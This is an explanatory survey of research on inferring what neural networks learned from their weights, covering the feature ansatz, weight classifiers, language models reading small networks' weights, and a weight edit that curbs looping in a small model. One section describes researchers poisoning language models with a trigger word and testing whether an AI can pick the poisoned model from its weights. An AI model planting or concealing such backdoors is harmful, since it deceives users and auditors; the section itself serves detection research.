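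So where the ansatz holds, we can learn from WᵀW, without running the network, which combinations of inputs affect the output, but not how they affect it. For example, the functions x₁² and −x₁² have gradients of opposite sign, which give identical tables.

Researchers usually test the ansatz with the cosine similarity of the two matrices, as *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse* (2024) describes. A high value is weaker evidence than it looks, because both matrices have a positive diagonal, and that alone makes them similar. For two unrelated random layers with as many neurons as inputs, the similarity of their WᵀW matrices is about 0.5, and with four times as many neurons as inputs it is about 0.8. Researchers should compare measured similarities with those values, or recompute them after subtracting the part of each matrix that is a multiple of the identity.

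### When the formula holds

For linear networks, the ansatz follows from the balance between layers. A network with a single output, f(x) = aᵀWx, has the gradient Wᵀa for every input, so the averaged table is WᵀaaᵀW. If the layers are balanced, aaᵀ = WWᵀ, and the table becomes WᵀWWᵀW = (WᵀW)², which gives α = 1/2.

*On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (Tansley, Massart and Cartis, 2025) extends this to L layers, with α = 1/L for the first layer. For example, in a chain of single neurons with all weights equal to 2, the squared first weight is 4. With two layers, the slope is 4 and its square is 16, and 16^(1/2) = 4. With three layers, the slope is 8 and its square is 64, and 64^(1/3) is also 4. The paper also proves that networks with unbalanced starting weights approach the relation when trained with weight decay, which removes the imbalance.

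The same paper gives counterexamples for nonlinear networks, in which the ansatz fails even though the network fits its training data arbitrarily well. A simpler example is rescaling ReLU neurons, which changes the first layer's WᵀW but not the network's function or its gradients with respect to the input. The ansatz therefore cannot hold both before and after rescaling. It describes the weights that training tends to produce rather than a necessary link between weights and function.

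*The Features at Convergence Theorem* (2025) replaces the ansatz with a formula derived for training with weight decay. The derivation is short. When training has converged, the gradient of the loss ℓ and the pull of weight decay λ cancel for every weight. Multiplying that condition by Wᵀ gives

WᵀW = −(1/λ) · average of ∇ₕℓ hᵀ

For a single weight w with input 1, target 1, loss ½(1 − w)² and λ = 0.25, training ends at w = 0.8. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is −0.2 · 0.8 = −0.16, and dividing by −0.25 gives 0.64, which is w². This formula applies to any matrix that multiplies the layer's input, but only with weight decay and full convergence. It contains the training examples and their errors, so it expresses the weights in terms of the data. Recovering the data from the weights is harder, because many data sets could produce the same average.

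The gradient table can also be used without a neural network. A recursive feature machine fits a kernel method, which predicts from similarities between examples. It then computes the table, uses it to reweight the inputs, and repeats. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) applied this to modular arithmetic, a task on which trained networks develop periodic weights, and found grokking in recursive feature machines too. A model can therefore learn which inputs matter without gradient descent on weights.

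### Classifiers trained on weights

The ansatz concerns a single layer, while another approach treats whole networks as data. In *Classifying the Classifier*, Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2020) trained about 16,000 image classifiers with different data sets, optimisers and other settings, and saved 320,000 snapshots of their weights. They then trained other networks to predict the settings from the weights. These networks recovered a good deal about the training setup, even from a short sequence of consecutive weights.

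In *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020) also predicted accuracy from simple statistics of the weights, with an R² above 0.98 on networks like those used to fit the predictor. Their predictors could rank networks with unfamiliar architectures or data sets by accuracy. Ranking is easier than predicting the accuracy itself, though, and a ranking can fail once training methods change, as the reversal of weighted alpha on current image models shows.

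A classifier can identify the data set a network was trained on without recovering what the network learned from it. The classifier only has to distinguish between the few data sets covered in its own training, and it can use any identifying difference in the weights, such as their scale or the traces of a particular optimiser.

The field has since broadened, and *WeightBench* (2026) describes three branches: understanding weights, learning compact representations of them, and generating new ones. Some newer classifiers have permutation symmetry built in, so reordering a network's neurons cannot change the answer, while others are language models. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, cites Weight Oracles, a project that fine-tuned language models to read weights with the help of external computation and reached up to 99 per cent accuracy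 at simulating small transformers.

A compact description of a network's weights can be accurate and still lose information the network needs to perform well. *Structure Is Not Enough* (Meynent, Melev and colleagues, 2025) studied autoencoders that compress a network's weights and reconstruct them. The reconstruction error was low, but the reconstructed networks performed worse than the originals. A neuron with weights 1 and −1 and inputs 100 and 99 illustrates how this happens. Its total input is 1, but if the autoencoder returns 0.98 for the first weight, the total becomes −1 and a ReLU neuron outputs zero. Adding a penalty for differences in the networks' outputs improved the reconstructions, but computing that penalty requires inputs as well as weights.

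### Reading weights as text

On 2 November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at MIT published a blog post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*. They printed the weights of small networks as rows of numbers, gave them to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and asked in ordinary language what each network had learned to do. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) lists the results. Astra named the game for all four game-playing networks, without tools or a list of candidates. It identified whether each of three image generators drew circles, squares or triangles, although Astra drew filled shapes as outlines. It named the training language of three small language models in all six attempts. In all four attempts from weights alone, it failed to tell which of two versions of a larger model, Gemma 3 270M, was sycophantic (inclined to flatter the user).

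Most of these results rest on one to four attempts. Kundu found no controls in the post, but Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) say in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* that it had a shuffled-weight control. In that paper's replication, Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each named the game in 12 out of 12 cases. Both fell to chance when Goworek and colleagues shuffled the weights within each matrix, so the models were using the arrangement of the weights.

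### How much comes from the first layer?

The game networks take a 10 × 10 grid as input, with separate channels for the player, moving objects, rewards and obstacles, and the prompt labels each channel. Every first-layer weight therefore corresponds to a known cell and kind of object. If an object never appears in a cell, the weights leaving that input keep their small starting values, like those of a pixel that is black in every image. The other weights grow. Adding up the weights leaving each cell gives a map of where objects appeared during training, and a person can recognise Breakout's paddle or Pac-Man's maze on it without a language model.

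To test whether Astra could read more than the map, Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games that were not in the original experiment, two of which they designed themselves. One was Whac-A-Mole, where the player walks to a mole and hits it with the "do nothing" action. Astra recovered the nine holes and named the game in all three runs. From an earlier, less-trained network that used only six holes, it recovered exactly those six. But it described the player as collecting a mole by stepping on it. For a game about an asteroid that must dodge a spaceship's bullets, it described the layout almost perfectly, but it called the game Frogger all three times and never identified the ship as the source of the bullets. Only one answer, for a shooting game, correctly identified what an unusual action does.

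What a network learned is harder to recover when its inputs have no spatial layout. Kundu trained networks on four Atari games using the console's 128 bytes of memory as input, and Claude named the right game in 14 of 20 attempts. Published lists show which byte holds which object's position, so knowledge from outside the weights probably helped. Claude also recognised all ten untrained networks in Kundu's experiments as untrained. Larger networks are also harder to read. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) reports that Liu and Yang (2026) found that Astra without tools reads networks of 353 weights reliably but does worse with 3,457.

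One special kind of network can be read completely from its weights. Astra had also written a Breakout network from scratch, without training it, and only 815 of its 20,486 weights are nonzero. Goworek and colleagues gave this network to Astra and to Claude, which could analyse the weights in Python but not run the network. Each wrote a program that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Some units track the ball's direction, others predict where it will land, and the next layer moves the paddle there. Nobody has shown that this works for trained networks, in which nearly all weights are nonzero and individual units may not have a describable function.

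### Structure from the weights, names from memory

Ahmed tested the same ability on image classifiers with about 125,000 weights, giving Claude the weights but no class names or tools. Claude correctly identified CIFAR-10 as the training dataset for the networks trained on it, and in two runs where it was asked for the classes, it listed all ten in the right order.

Ahmed then reordered the outputs of one CIFAR-10 network. Permutation symmetry does not cover the output neurons, since each has a fixed meaning, but the change leaves the learned structure intact. Claude found that outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7 now formed a group. These were the vehicles. It nevertheless assigned classes by CIFAR-10's usual order, read automobile and truck as deer and horse, and got all nine pairs of classes it interpreted wrong. The grouping came from the weights and the names came from memory. Ahmed ran this control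 only once, but other results point the same way:

- Claude took two networks trained on handwritten Japanese characters for networks trained on MNIST digits.
- It described a satellite-image classifier with 99.57 per cent accuracy as trained on animal photographs, and called the output for trees "frog".
- It named CIFAR-10 for three networks trained on photographs of fast food.

Some of Claude's inferences about training were much better than those about the network's subject. Batch normalisation keeps a running variance that starts at 1 and, by default, retains 90 per cent of its old value at each update. In a network that Ahmed had stopped after three updates, many of these values were close to 0.9³ = 0.729, and Claude correctly inferred that the network had trained for about three steps.

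Kundu found a similar division in small language models. In all 15 runs, Claude included the attention head that copies earlier text in its answer but gave the training language as English, although two of the three models had learned Python or Japanese in Roman letters. Fazl Barez of Oxford, cited in Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*, thinks such abilities probably come from training on earlier experiments by human researchers.

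### Searching for a poisoned model

If weights could reveal hidden behaviour, an auditor could check a model without running it. Goworek and colleagues tested this with language models of 190 million weights. They poisoned some of the models so that a trigger word would make them produce gibberish. They then gave Astra the weights of one clean and one poisoned model, told it that one was poisoned, and allowed it only to read files.

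| Task | Correct choices by Astra |
|---|---|
| Poison mixed in throughout training | 10 of 10 |
| Poison added by extra training at the end | 7 of 10 |
| Malicious or harmless adapter | 23 of 32 |
| Adapter with or without a hidden trigger | 13 of 32 and 17 of 32 |

Guessing gets at least 7 out of 10 right about 17 per cent of the time, so only the first and third results are good evidence of an ability. The last row gives results for two levels of reasoning effort, both at chance.

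Despite these successes, Astra did not identify the trigger or describe what the malicious model does in any of these tasks. In the first task, it noticed that a few rare tokens had trained embeddings in the poisoned model but embeddings that still looked freshly initialised in the clean one, and it took these tokens for the trigger. The tokens more likely came from the gibberish, which drew on the whole vocabulary. As with the game maps, the weights showed which inputs occurred during training.

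Access to computation may help. When Kundu gave Claude a Python session with the vocabulary and embeddings, Claude picked the sycophantic version of Gemma in all six runs. But in a forced choice between two models, a reader can succeed by spotting any difference that happens to accompany the fault.

### Editing 0.016 per cent of a language model

The result that drew most attention was an edit to Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model that tends to repeat its reasoning until it runs out of space. On the MATH-500 test, 93 per cent of its answers hit the limit of 32,768 tokens. Takehi and colleagues gave Astra the weights, a Python session and up to 50 batches of practice problems to run through the model. Astra changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016 per cent of the total, without computing gradients. The model's score rose from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent, and the share of answers hitting the limit fell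 to 33.1 per cent.

Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, worked out what the edit does. It affects 64 neurons in each of two layers, 15 and 19, through the weights W that carry their outputs onwards:

W′ = W − 6uuᵀW

Here u is a direction of length 1 in the model's activations. If a neuron used to add 2 units along u, it now adds 2 − 12 = −10, so the edit reverses the signal and makes it five times as strong. The signal is related to the loops, since these neurons added 40 to 56 per cent more along u in answers that looped than in answers that finished. But Astra found u partly by running forward passes, so this is not an example of reading weights alone.

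The higher score also does not mean that the model learned mathematics. The unedited model scores 41.0 per cent with its separate thinking stage turned off. Takehi and colleagues found no comparable gain for Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, and Kundu found none either in a replication.

Syed also supplied the missing baselines, using gradient descent to train small sets of weights on the model's own correct answers. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the unedited model scored 15.4 per cent:

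| Weights trained | How Syed chose them | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | Largest gradients | 39.0% |
| 1,398 | Largest gradients | 42.9% |
| 1,398 | At random | 16.3% |
| 139,750 | At random | 43.4% |

An edit of about Astra's size can therefore stop the loops from almost anywhere in the model, if gradient descent sets the values. Claude found another remedy in Kundu's replication. Rescaling the model's final layer and adjusting the scores of two tokens, "Wait" and the one that ends the thinking stage, raised the MATH-500 score from 6.7 to 58.1 per cent.

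Astra's edit still had a distinct effect. At the full token limit it scored 52.1 per cent in Syed's tests, against about 46 per cent for his edits, and adding one of his at half strength raised the score to 62.2 per cent. But since several remedies work, the success of Astra's edit does not show that looping is stored in the weights it changed. Changing those weights can correct the fault even though it may have arisen elsewhere.

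### The same responses from different connections

These attempts all try to infer behaviour from weights, but weights can also contain information that behaviour doesn't reveal. *Learning reveals invisible structure in low-rank RNNs* (2026) argues this for low-rank recurrent networks, which feed their activations back into themselves at every step through a matrix with few nonzero singular values. Networks with identical responses can differ in their connections, in the traces earlier training left in those connections, and in how they learn the next task.

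A network with two neurons illustrates this. Neuron 1 receives the input, passes half its activation back to itself at each step, and provides the output. The connection from neuron 1 to neuron 2 has weight s = 0, so neuron 2 is always silent. The connection from neuron 2 back to neuron 1 has weight v, which is 0 in network A and 2 in network B. Both weight matrices have rank 1. Because v only multiplies the activation of a silent neuron, A and B have the same activations and output for every input.

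We now train both networks on a new task, in which an input of 1 should produce an output of 0.5 after one step, as before, but 0.45 after two steps instead of 0.25. The output after two steps is 0.25 + sv. Its rate of change with s is v, which is 2 in network B, so gradient descent can raise s to 0.1 and solve the task. In network A, s and v are both zero, so both gradients are zero and neuron 2 stays silent throughout training. Changing the self-connection does not help, because that would move the output after one step away from 0.5.

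The weight of 2 in network B may be left over from an earlier task that used neuron 2, or it may be a starting value. The final weights alone cannot show which, but a snapshot from before training would. Weight decay gradually erases this evidence, because while neuron 2 outputs zero, v receives no gradient and only the decay changes it. If each step shrinks v by 0.1 per cent, v halves about every 690 steps and network B slowly turns into network A.
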